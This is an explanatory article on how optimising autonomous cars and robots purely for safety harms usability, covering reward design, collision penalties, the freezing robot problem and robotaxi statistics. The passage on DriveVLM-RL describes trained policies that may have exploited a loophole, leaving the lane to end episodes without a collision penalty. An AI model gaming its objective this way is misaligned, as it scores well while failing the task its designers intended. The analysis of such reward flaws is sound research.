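# Usability trade-offs when autonomous systems are optimised only for safety

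## What it means to optimise a system for safety alone

An autonomous system acts without a person directing each step, so its designers have to decide in advance what counts as doing well. One option is to minimise accidents. A car with no other goal should stay parked, because no drive could result in fewer than zero crashes.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a car surrounded by other cars on a highway. The car cannot rule out a crash, because another car could always steer into it. On any highway with more than two lanes, a car will sooner or later be in that position, so a rule against ever being there "amounts to staying in the parking lot". *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving* (2022) reaches the same conclusion by considering overtaking, where the only way to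 guarantee safety is not to overtake. Applied to every manoeuvre, the same reasoning rules out driving altogether.

A self-driving car optimised only for safety would stay parked, and nobody runs a service that way. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in China and abroad in the third quarter of 2026, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). All these vehicles fall somewhere on a scale with the parked car at the far end, and a designer moves a vehicle towards that end by giving more weight to avoiding crashes and less to finishing the trip. The practical question is how far a designer can go before the extra caution does more harm than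 good.

### The basic terms

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to make as large or as small as possible. For a car it might be the expected number of collisions per trip. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set this out formally. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions in every situation the car may meet. Each drive τ that the policy produces gets a score G(τ), and the policy's own score is the average over all the drives it might produce:

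J(π) = E[G(τ)]

The optimiser ranks policies by J, so anything G leaves out has no effect on the choice. This is a serious problem for driving, where G should include many things. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. If G counts only collisions, a three-hour trip across town scores the same as a twenty-minute one, provided neither ends in a collision. People are responsible for such a result. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the engineers who choose a vehicle's objectives must also decide how to trade them off when they conflict, and that this choice deserves more scrutiny than the rare dilemmas philosophers discuss.

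A constraint is a limit that the system must respect whatever it would gain by breaking it, such as "Never enter a junction unless the chance of a collision is below a stated level". *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) compares penalties with constraints in simulated traffic at an intersection. One learning agent earned 1.0 for reaching its goal and lost between 1.0 and 5.0 for a collision and up to 0.05 for each action, so it could in principle accept more risk to save time. Another could choose only among actions that had already passed a safety check. It never incurred the collision penalty and only had to optimise for reaching the goal faster. Replacing the penalty with a constraint didn't by itself remove excess caution. When the intersection was empty, the car still braked hard by default, because hard braking was always safe there.

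Where the limit sits matters a great deal, and following distance shows how much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at the automotive technology company Mobileye, require a car to keep enough room to stop behind the car in front if that car suddenly brakes. In slightly simplified notation, the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car may go on accelerating at up to a during its response time ρ, and after that it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that the rule assumes of the car in front. Take both cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ at half a second, a at 2 m/s² and b at 6 m/s², all values for illustration. With B at 8 m/s² the gap comes to about 39 metres. If B grows without limit, which is the most cautious assumption available,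 the last term vanishes and the gap grows to about 95 metres. The rule then treats every moving car ahead as if it stood still, and normal traffic cannot flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to fix reasonable values for these parameters, because every value is an assumption about what other drivers will do.

Usability is how well a system lets people do what they use it for, taking into account delay, discomfort and interruptions. The same safety margin can barely affect usability or greatly reduce it, depending on the traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a car waiting for a gap at an intersection. On a quiet road, letting one more vehicle pass adds a negligible delay, and passengers will probably prefer it. In dense traffic, a gap with only several metres to spare may be the last for an unacceptably long time.

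Exposure is the amount of activity, such as kilometres or trips, over which people run a risk. Accident counts mean little without it. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The choice of unit also matters. Based on California figures in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Waymo's collisions, counting any contact however minor, fell by roughly 29 percent per ride and about two-fifths per mile between the second and third quarters of 2026. The drop per mile was larger because the share of miles driven with nobody aboard rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. The parked car has no accidents and no exposure, so its accident rate is undefined rather than zero.

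Overcaution is caution that does more harm, by reducing usability or adding risk elsewhere, than it prevents. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) gives examples such as stopping at a yield sign when the priority road is clear, and staying behind a slow truck when the outside lane is free and the car has the power to pass. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a car may change lanes only into a gap so large that no other driver has to adjust. That is one reading of "being careful", but in busy traffic the car will hardly ever change lanes and will hold up everyone behind it.

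Slowness alone doesn't meet the definition, which requires a comparison. Driving very slowly past a school gate may be exactly right. Excessive caution can also add risk, as well as lose time. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which gathers experts' views, notes that staying behind another vehicle may carry little risk at first but more as the hesitation continues and the surrounding traffic changes. One of the experts wanted automated vehicles to match the prevailing speed, even if it differs from the posted limit, when rigid rule-following would raise the risk.

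### The claim in four steps

The case against optimising for safety alone is a chain:

1. Optimising for safety alone produces more caution than people accept.
2. Users avoid the system, and others on the road react to it.
3. Some of the activity moves to riskier alternatives.
4. Total harm can then rise, even if the system itself has fewer accidents.

Each link in this argument is an empirical claim that could be false. People may accept considerable caution, particularly if it delays them by only seconds or if they chose the system because it drives gently. Whether they stay or leave needs to be measured, but much of the engineering literature assumes the answer. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) calls it "reasonable to assume" that some riders will go elsewhere if a car gets a reputation for arriving five minutes later than its competitors.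 That is probably reasonable, but a competitor may well be another autonomous car. If that car is just as safe, the first car's maker loses money when riders switch, but no more people are injured.

Waymo's record in California shows how hard it is to measure whether safety measures push riders towards riskier travel. In May 2026 the company took its cars off freeways to investigate their safety around construction sites, and it began to bring them back at the end of July. Hubbard puts its rides at roughly 315,000 a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September. The timing fits the idea that riders drop a service when safety measures make it slower, but it also fits an ordinary summer lull. We also can't tell from ride counts what the missing riders did instead, and switching raises harm only when the replacement is riskier. Someone who drove instead of hailing a robotaxi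 may have added risk, while someone who stayed at home avoided the road risk of a trip.

Reactions on the street are easier to see, though the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Paul Haddad lives in Franklin Hills, a part of Los Angeles where parked cars often leave only one passable lane on narrow, winding streets. Drivers there use hand signals to agree on who backs up. In *Driverless cars don’t need to be in a crash*, Haddad (2026) complained that Waymos freeze and leave the human drivers to get out of it, often with a three-point turn and a long detour. He also worried about ambulances and fire engines. These problems don't appear in crash counts unless they lead to a collision.

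A cautious system may still reduce total harm even if riders leave and some of them choose a more dangerous alternative. This depends on how many people switch, how much riskier their alternative is and how many crashes the caution prevented. The net safety effect is the change in total harm after accounting for substitution and effects on third parties.

### Switching off and declining

Disuse means switching off, ignoring or not choosing an automated system that would have helped, and the form it takes depends on who controls the vehicle. Driver assistance, such as lane keeping, supports a person who is still driving, and a driver who finds it irritating can often switch it off. Riders in a driverless service don't have that option, so those who find the car too timid can only decline to ride. Waymo's rules forbid passengers to touch the vehicle's controls, and Infobae notes that teenagers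 who break the rules risk a fine or the loss of their account.

A driver who switches off an assistance function still makes the same trip in the same car, so exposure stays the same and the risk per kilometre rises by however much the function had reduced it. A rider who declines a robotaxi may do almost anything instead, depending on who they are. Waymo now lets 13-year-olds travel alone in several American cities with a guardian's permission. A 13-year-old who gives up on the service won't drive instead, but a parent might drive them, or the family might use one of Uber's teenage accounts. An adult with a car might drive, which carries a different risk. Evidence about drivers switching off assistance functions therefore applies only partly to robotaxis.

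A car can log when its driver turns a function off, but a person who never opens the app leaves no record. Haddad's neighbours can't opt out in either way. They didn't choose the cars, and Haddad says their council representative agrees with them but can do nothing because a state agency decides.

### Two causes of the same stop

A robotaxi stopped in a lane with nothing obvious in front of it may be overcautious or incompetent. It is overcautious if its software has read the scene correctly but its objective penalises any chance of a collision so heavily that waiting scores better than going. It is incompetent if the software cannot identify what is ahead or predict what another driver will do, and the car has made a fallback stop, the halt a system makes when it cannot continue with confidence. The two look the same to a bystander. Haddad's letter does not contain enough information to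 tell whether the frozen Waymos failed to interpret a waved hand, or interpreted it correctly but gave too much weight to the risk of squeezing past a parked van.

Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes stops with many different causes. Sudden braking, often for debris that was not there, was the most common source of injury among people testing the cars. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine found that autonomous vehicles made dangerous stops for harmless roadside objects. Contractors for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described software that shut down and halted the car. Power cuts have left robotaxis blocking traffic, and a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 of them in the road. Only the stops for roadside objects give much reason to blame the safety objective, and poor recognition explains those equally well. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's remote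 staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, which gives a sense of how often the cars need help but not why.

Overcaution and incompetence need different fixes, and applying the wrong one is dangerous. For overcaution, designers can give progress more weight or loosen a constraint. For incompetence, they need better sensing and prediction, or more training on the kind of scene that defeated the car. If a car cannot recognise a closed lane, giving progress more weight will send it into that lane, though it can make the same error without the added weight. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that three Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that a day later another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing the traffic. Waymo said that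 the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reported that the recall that followed concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control. These cars were not cautious enough, but a heavier penalty on collisions would have done little to help because the software failed to recognise the situation.

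In practice, an unnecessary stop can have several causes at once. If the software gives a shape in the road a 2 percent chance of being a person, whether the car stops depends on both that estimate and the penalty the objective assigns to hitting someone. Engineers can separate the two by replaying the scene in simulation with a correct description of every object and its next movement. If the car then drives on, its perception or prediction was at fault. If it still waits, they should examine the objective and the constraints.

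## Working out what a safety objective asks the system to do

A designer can learn a lot about an objective before training by asking which behaviour would score best under it. For a safety objective, the first thing to check is the denominator. "Fewer deaths" can mean fewer in total, per kilometre or per trip, and a fleet can improve any of these figures without making anyone's journey safer.

### The denominator

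If the objective is to minimise total deaths, the best fleet is one that never drives. Minimising deaths per kilometre rules that out, because a parked fleet has no rate, but it favours low-risk kilometres even when they make the trip longer. Suppose a direct route of 10 km carries a risk of 2 deaths per hundred million kilometres, and a 25 km detour on quieter roads carries a risk of 1. Taking the detour halves the rate but raises the passenger's chance of dying on the trip by a quarter, from 20 to 25 in a hundred million. Kilometres driven with nobody aboard also dilute the rate, as they did in Waymo's California figures.

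Measuring deaths per trip removes the reward for detours and empty running. A fleet can still improve its score by turning down hard trips, such as those in snow or across a busy city centre. The people it turns down travel some other way, and any deaths on those journeys are counted outside the fleet's statistics.

Whether collisions are counted per episode or per kilometre can change which of two objectives looks safer. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares twelve objectives by training a driving policy on each in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policies learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, so the reward function serves as the objective. One reward function gave −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Another, Revolve-auto, was code that a language model had written and refined. The first policy collided in 8 percent of its training episodes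 and the second in 93 percent, but the first covered 14 metres per episode and the second 1,284 metres. The reported rates per kilometre are 131 collisions for the first and 0.81 for the second. The 131 is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since 0.083 collisions in 14 metres is about 6 per kilometre, but the second policy has the lower rate in either case.

Regulators' statistics have similar weaknesses. California requires companies to report disengagements, the moments when a test car's autonomous mode switches off or its safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a nervous safety driver will lower the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles per collision, because many takeovers prevent crashes. They also show that measuring progress, which ought to protect usability, can mislead too. If an objective rewards the fraction of the route completed, a service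 that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though they would prefer the second service for their own commutes.

Scoring the system on a fixed list of trips closes most of these gaps. The full formula for J averages over a set of starting situations as well as over everything the policy might do. If that set contains every trip people ask for, a refused trip still counts in the average, as a drive on which the car never moved. The designer then has to decide how to score that drive relative to one where the car arrives and one where it crashes.

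### Scoring a parked car, an arrival and a crash

Knox and colleagues built a test from these three cases. The first car stays where it was last parked, the second reaches its destination, and the third drives well until it crashes halfway there. Almost anyone would rank the arrival first, the parked car second and the crash last. An objective that ranks them differently has a flaw that training cannot fix.

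When the order is right, the scores also imply a tolerance for risk. Give the parked car 0, the successful trip 1 and the crash −C. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest crash, driving scores p − (1 − p)C on average. This equals the parked car's 0 when p/(1 − p) = C, that is, when the car completes C successful trips for every crash. For a 10 km trip, the car covers C full trips plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so the distance is

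(C + 0.5) × 10 km per crash.

This is the indifference point, the accident rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. At any higher rate, staying parked scores better. With C = 100, the indifference point is one crash every 1,005 km. Even though that penalty is a hundred times the value of a trip, a car that crashed every 1,100 km would outscore one that never left its parking space. To make driving score worse than parking at any rate above one crash per 500,000 km, C would have to be about 50,000. The indifference point is not a target, since fewer crashes always score better.

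Judging the collision penalty C also requires knowing what a trip earns and how long it is. If every arrival earns 1 point regardless of distance, C = 100 allows one crash every 201 km on 2 km trips, but one every 5,025 km on 50 km trips.

For any other set of scores,

successful trips per crash = (parked − crash) / (success − parked).

This form makes two mistakes easy to see. If a crash scores higher than staying parked, the numerator is negative and driving beats parking at any crash rate. If a successful trip scores the same as staying parked, the denominator is zero and no number of safe arrivals can make up for a single crash, so the best policy is never to drive. An objective that counts only collisions makes this second mistake.

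Some recent reward functions are simple enough to check by hand. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) gives a planner a reward equal to its rate of progress if it avoids a collision and −1 if it doesn't. A crash cancels the reward for any earlier progress, so driving safely scores higher than staying parked, and staying parked scores higher than crashing. But the crash penalty, C, is only 1, so a policy that crashed on every second attempt would tie with a parked car. Training also penalises departures from what the planner learned by imitating human drivers, which encourages better driving than the reward alone would.

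*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward that gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 15 for leaving the road. If only these terms counted and a parked car scored 0, a policy that arrived on two of every seven trips and hit another vehicle on the other five would score the same as staying parked. If it hit pedestrians or cyclists instead, it would need to arrive on three of every eight trips to break even. The full reward also includes rewards for speed and progress and a penalty for jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), and a designer can limit risk separately from the reward, so these figures describe only part of the specification. They show that a penalty can look large beside the other numbers in a reward table and still be too small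 to make frequent collisions score worse than not driving.

The test can also reveal that an objective rewards standing still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes, among the rewards in use, small bonuses for every time step without a collision. Suppose the bonus is 0.01, the simulator takes ten steps a second and an episode lasts up to ten minutes. A car that stays parked collects 60 points, while a car that arrives after five minutes, ending the episode, collects 30. Even if driving carried no risk, the reward for arriving would have to be more than 30 points for driving to score higher than staying parked.

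### What the test found in 2021

Knox and colleagues applied the test to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They surveyed 19 publications and studied 10 closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. They were able to score the three cases for nine of the 10. Seven of those nine reward functions scored crashing halfway higher than staying parked.

None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's. Knox and colleagues set that benchmark by taking the crash rate of American drivers of that age and multiplying it by 37 to allow for alcohol. By their estimate, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine. The benchmark is rough, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so it shouldn't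 be held to road standards.

These findings are dated and concern research prototypes rather than cars in service, but the reasons behind them still apply. Many objectives reward progress as it happens, so a car that crashes halfway has already received half its reward. Others penalise every second of delay. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) repeats an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. If the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision, the car scores higher by driving into the obstacle.

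All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by hand until the learner behaved acceptably. This process favours a low collision penalty because a learner with a high penalty may never start driving.

### Learners that stop moving

A policy drives badly at the start of its training. Suppose it reaches its destination on one trip in ten and crashes on the rest. With C = 100, its average score for driving is 0.1 − 0.9 × 100, or about −90, against 0 for staying put. Trying to drive lowers its average score, so it learns to stay put. That is the better choice at its current skill, but it no longer gathers the experience that would make it a better driver. Knox and colleagues call this a conservative local optimum, a state in which every small change to the policy lowers the score even though a very different policy would score much higher.

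They don't think a weak starting policy justifies a lenient objective. The objective should reflect how much risk is tolerable on a real road, which doesn't depend on how well the current policy drives. They propose writing down the true collision weight, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. With C = 0.1, a beginner that succeeds one time in ten scores 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, so driving scores slightly higher than parking and practice can begin. A good starting policy, perhaps learned from human driving, would also help.

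Changing the reward to make learning easier, known as reward shaping, is risky when the changes stay in place. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed used it. One of these penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Temporarily reducing the collision weight avoids this problem because the final stage of training uses the true objective. Knox and colleagues proposed this approach but did not test it.

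### Training results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have produced this trap in practice. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained cars in CARLA with only a collision penalty, using two learning algorithms. In testing, the cars averaged about 0.4 km/h, completed 1 percent of their routes and never reached a destination without a collision. This behaviour is consistent with the three-case test, since arriving was worth no more than staying parked.

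Wasif and colleagues also tested LORD, which penalises a car when the scene resembles a description of something dangerous. The car averaged 0.17 km/h. With LORD-Speed, a variant that also takes account of speed, it averaged 18.9 km/h and completed 87 percent of its routes, but only 67 percent without a collision, and its average speed at impact rose from 0.02 to 2.8 km/h. Their own, more elaborate reward depended on a similar component. When they removed the part that covers speed, lane position, heading and stability, the car's average speed fell from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h. Wasif and colleagues describe this part as a safety veto, but it also rewards the car for driving at a suitable speed.

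The policy that covered 14 metres per episode may be a different case. *DriveVLM-RL* describes a car that "barely moves", yet reports an average speed of 15 km/h, at which 14 metres takes less than four seconds. Episodes also ended when a car strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane, and the collision-only reward did not penalise this. Some of these cars may have avoided collisions by quickly driving out of the lane. If so, that was a loophole, a way to score well that the designer never intended.

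In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order of training stages. They began with a planner that had learned by imitating human drivers and tended to brake early and stop short. One stage of further training used a reward that weighted progress heavily. The other gave no reward to paths that failed its safety checks, and rewarded the rest by how close they ended to the human driver's endpoint. Scores below are out of 100.

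| Order of training | Progress | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 88.8 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 85.7 |
| Safety only | 81.5 | 99.1 | 97.7 | 89.7 |
| Both together | 85.4 | 98.0 | 94.2 | 85.9 |
| Safety, then progress | 83.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 90.2 |
| Progress, then safety | 88.9 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 91.8 |

Training for progress first and safety second recovered the lost progress and was almost as safe as the reverse order. The planner still had collisions, falling 1.4 points short of a perfect collision score, against 1.1 for the planner trained for safety first. The difference is small on the scale, but it makes the shortfall about a quarter larger. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the combined score, in which progress makes up five twelfths of the part that the safety factors multiply. The recorded human drivers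 scored 87.5 for progress and 100 for avoiding collisions, so the winning planner made slightly more progress than they did but was less safe.

Ye and colleagues also tried the sequence on a second planner, whose original training had favoured progress. Its collision score rose from 98.1 to 98.6 and its progress score fell from 86.5 to 85.9. This fits the idea behind the remedy that Knox and colleagues suggested, although Ye and colleagues switched from one reward to another instead of gradually raising a weight. Their planners could also already drive, so the experiment shows how to correct excessive caution in a competent planner, not how to get an untrained one to start moving.

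Raising the penalty for unsafe driving does not reliably make a system safer. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) of Toyota trained driving policies on a fixed set of simulated drives and varied the penalty for colliding or leaving the road or route. With a penalty of 5, the policy completed 43.7 percent of its route in ordinary scenes and collided in 46.2 percent of emergencies, such as a vehicle cutting across its path. At 10, completion rose to 46.5 percent and collisions fell to 28.1 percent. At 20, completion fell to 34.5 percent and collisions rose to 37.2 percent. With only 20 emergency scenes, that last rise may be noise, but there is no sign that the extra caution at 20 prevented any collisions.

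Noguchi and Yamamoto compared policies trained on different data and found that those that completed more of their routes in ordinary driving avoided fewer collisions in emergencies. Their figures are, however, evidence against a general law that progress reduces safety. The policy with the best record in emergencies collided in 17.9 percent of them, but it completed only 16 percent of its routes and collided in 69.3 percent of ordinary scenes. Another completed 72 percent of its routes and collided in 35.8 percent of ordinary scenes and 74.7 percent of emergencies. A tendency to stop helps when a vehicle suddenly blocks the way, but it evidently did not make a policy safe the rest of the time. Because a collision also ends the drive, crashes caused some of the lost progress.

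The training data mattered as much as the reward. With the reward held fixed, changing the mix of drives in the training data moved route completion between 40.7 and 72 percent. Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that data full of random swerving makes driving straight look good by comparison, while data that repeats the same few actions, many of them ending in crashes, trains the policy to avoid those actions. A designer can therefore learn from the objective what the training rewards, but the trained car may still be more cautious than the objective requires. Even with a sensible objective, a planner can freeze if it predicts that every path is dangerous, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

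None of these experiments shows how a deployed car would behave. In the benchmark that Ye and colleagues used for the scores above, each planned path lasts four seconds and other road users do not react to it, so the driver behind never responds to a hesitant car. The cars in *DriveVLM-RL* received an overhead view built from the simulator's labels, so they did not have to recognise anything. Wasif and colleagues say that their system still needs testing on real vehicles. The crash rates are also too high to carry over to real roads. Policies that collide in a third of short scenes can show in which direction a change in the reward shifts behaviour, but a few hundred scenes cannot distinguish a car that crashes every 500,000 km from one that crashes every million. Simulators have no passengers, so these experiments cannot measure whether people would stop using the service.

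### What the objective leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) observes that leaving something out of an objective "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, and Knox and colleagues use this passage as one of their checks. If an objective counts only the car's own collisions, the optimiser will delay passengers, or an ambulance queuing behind, for any length of time to reduce collision risk even slightly.

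Reward functions often omit comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine publications that left it out entirely. Noguchi and Yamamoto also left it out, and measured the result. In ordinary driving, their main policy had a forward-and-back jerk of 0.75 m/s³, compared with 0.28 to 0.60 for the four standard imitation-trained models in their comparison. They had expected the higher jerk because nothing in the reward discouraged it.

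Several recent designs add the missing penalty for stops. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats a dangerous stoppage as an accident, with the same penalty of 10 as a collision. When the passenger has asked for a fast drive, *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises an unnecessary stop as much as it rewards a correct one. Both designs need a way to tell which stops are unnecessary or dangerous. A simulator can provide this information, but a car that has failed to see a pedestrian would classify a stop for that pedestrian as unnecessary. Penalising the delay itself avoids the need to classify stops, and it follows the textbook advice, repeated by Knox and colleagues, to measure outcomes rather than prescribe behaviour.

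Safety objectives can also omit severity, and researchers disagree about how to include it. With one flat penalty, a scrape while parking counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Abouelazm and colleagues favour penalties that reflect severity, and describe one that grows with v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) warns against giving different unsafe events different penalties. If leaving the road is penalised less than a collision, a car may learn to drive off the road instead of avoiding collisions. Both concerns are reasonable. A car that can no longer avoid an impact should drive onto the verge rather than hit a pedestrian, but driving onto the verge must still be penalised more than braking in good time. A designer can check this by comparing the scores for a drive that ends on the verge and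 one where the car brakes in time.

Adding terms to the objective can create problems. *CorrectionPlanner* uses only collisions and progress, partly because too many signals make training harder. Terms can also overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of an objective that penalises collisions and also charges for repairs, which counts damage to the car twice. Designers must separately decide how to combine the terms, whether by weighting them, ranking them or turning some into constraints.

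No list will be complete, so Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty on the system's impact on its surroundings, to cover whatever the designer forgot. Knox and colleagues caution that this may have the same problems as reward shaping. A parked car has almost no impact on its surroundings, so a heavy enough penalty would keep it parked.

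## Finding where excess caution enters the system

The software can be more cautious than its objective requires when it predicts where people will go, when it decides whether an object is a hazard, and when it stops to ask for help.

### Prediction: the freezing robot

When a robot crosses a crowded space and the scene becomes too complex, its planner can classify every way forward as dangerous, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010, and *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) repeats their definition. The problem also affects factory robots that work alongside people and robots that help people dress.

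Excess caution starts to enter the system because the robot has to plan several seconds ahead. It can measure where a person is now, but the person may turn, stop or speed up. Suppose the planner assumes only that nobody walks faster than 1.3 metres per second, roughly an average walking pace. A person could then be anywhere in a circle of about 5 m² after one second and about 21 m² after two. If people stand at random in a room, with one for every 5 m², their circles together cover about 65 percent of the floor after one second and nearly 99 percent after two. A planner that must avoid everywhere a person could be after two seconds has almost nowhere to send the robot. Real predictors are less conservative because they account for the direction each person is walking, but their uncertainty also grows with time.

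Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, call this an "uncertainty explosion". Researchers first tried to shrink the circles by making the robot replan more often or by modelling more accurately how each person walks, but Fan and colleagues explain that this isn't enough. Even a robot that had every person's exact future path could freeze, because in a dense crowd those paths may leave no gap wide enough for it. People get through such crowds because others shift slightly to let them pass, and a forecast that treats each person separately leaves that out.

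Sun and colleagues show the omission with a robot and a pedestrian who approach a doorway from opposite sides. The doorway is wide enough for both. A conventional planner works in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

x_h = the path x that maximises P_h(x)

x_r = the path x that maximises P_r(x), subject to S(x, x_h) ≥ γ

P_h and P_r measure how strongly the human and the robot favour each path, S measures how safe two paths are together, and γ is the minimum safety required. The robot doesn't appear in the first line, so the planner predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through as if alone. The second line then makes the robot do all the avoiding, so it gives way unnecessarily. Lowering γ might get the robot through the door, but would also let it pass closer to people who really won't move over.

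A better planner chooses both paths at once, maximising P_r(x_r) + P_h(x_h) subject to S(x_r, x_h) ≥ γ. The predicted human path can now bend to make room, by an amount that depends on the pedestrian's flexibility, meaning their willingness to depart from the path they would take if nothing were in the way. Sun and colleagues argue that joint planning can still fail because people's flexibility changes when they meet someone at close quarters. When the planner used a flexibility value measured in open space, it predicted that the pedestrian would slow down before the door and then dart through, and it planned a similarly aggressive move for the robot. When it predicted how flexibility would change from moment to moment, the robot and the pedestrian passed through together. Sun and colleagues call this an anecdotal case study; it explains the mechanism well but doesn't show how often the problem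 occurs.

A complete stop is the easiest sign of excess caution to spot, but performance falls well before a robot stops. Sun and colleagues cite one earlier study in which performance worsened threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not literally freeze until 0.55. At lower densities, a robot may take needless detours or creep forward, as when an autonomous car edges across an intersection. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) add in *Frozone* that a frozen robot may oscillate indefinitely instead of halting. A test that counts only full stops would miss much of this, so engineers should also measure how journey time changes with the number of people nearby. If delays grow with the crowd even though the robot has located everyone correctly, prediction is a likely cause.

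The freezing robot problem also complicates the replay test, in which engineers give the software a correct description of a scene and see whether it still waits. If the simulated people follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does, a planner that doesn't expect people to make room for the robot may still wait even when the description is correct. The engineers could then wrongly conclude that the objective is causing the wait. To avoid this mistake, they need to simulate people who react to the robot.

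One remedy is to train the robot among others that also avoid collisions, so that it learns to coordinate with them. Fan and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues developed Frozone, a method that doesn't require anyone to make room. It identifies pedestrians about to cut across the robot's path, predicts where they will be a moment later, draws a boundary around those positions and steers the robot around it with as small a turn as possible. They report that this reduced freezing by more than 80 percent in difficult scenarios, but accept that beyond a certain crowd density freezing is hard to avoid completely unless people cooperate.

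This definition of freezing also includes a case that better prediction can't solve. If people stand still in front of the robot and the gaps between them are less than twice its required clearance, every way forward breaks that requirement. For example, a robot that must keep half a metre from people can't pass between two who are standing 90 cm apart. Their positions are already certain, so the designer has to reconsider the clearance, find another route or give the robot a way to ask them to move.

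In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) tried the last of these in simulation. They trained a robot that could beep to clear its path and compared it with an existing method that could only avoid people. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Pedestrians | Method | Arrived | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Avoidance only | 96.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | With beeping | 97.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
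| 10 | Avoidance only | 92.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | With beeping | 90.4 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| 15 | Avoidance only | 77.8 | 6.4 | 15.8 |
| 15 | With beeping | 88.0 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | Avoidance only | 70.0 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| 20 | With beeping | 90.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

With 15 pedestrians, beeping almost eliminated timeouts but nearly doubled collisions. With 20, it reduced both. Getting a robot moving again can therefore make it more or less safe, and a designer can't tell which without testing at the pedestrian density the robot will meet. The reward may partly explain the collisions, since the robot earned up to 1 point for arriving and lost only 0.25 for coming too close to someone. The simulated pedestrians also moved aside whenever the robot beeped within range, which real shoppers may not do.

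### Detection: thresholds and false alarms

A car can also brake unnecessarily on a clear road if it mistakes a harmless object for a hazard or detects something that isn't there. Engineers call this phantom braking.

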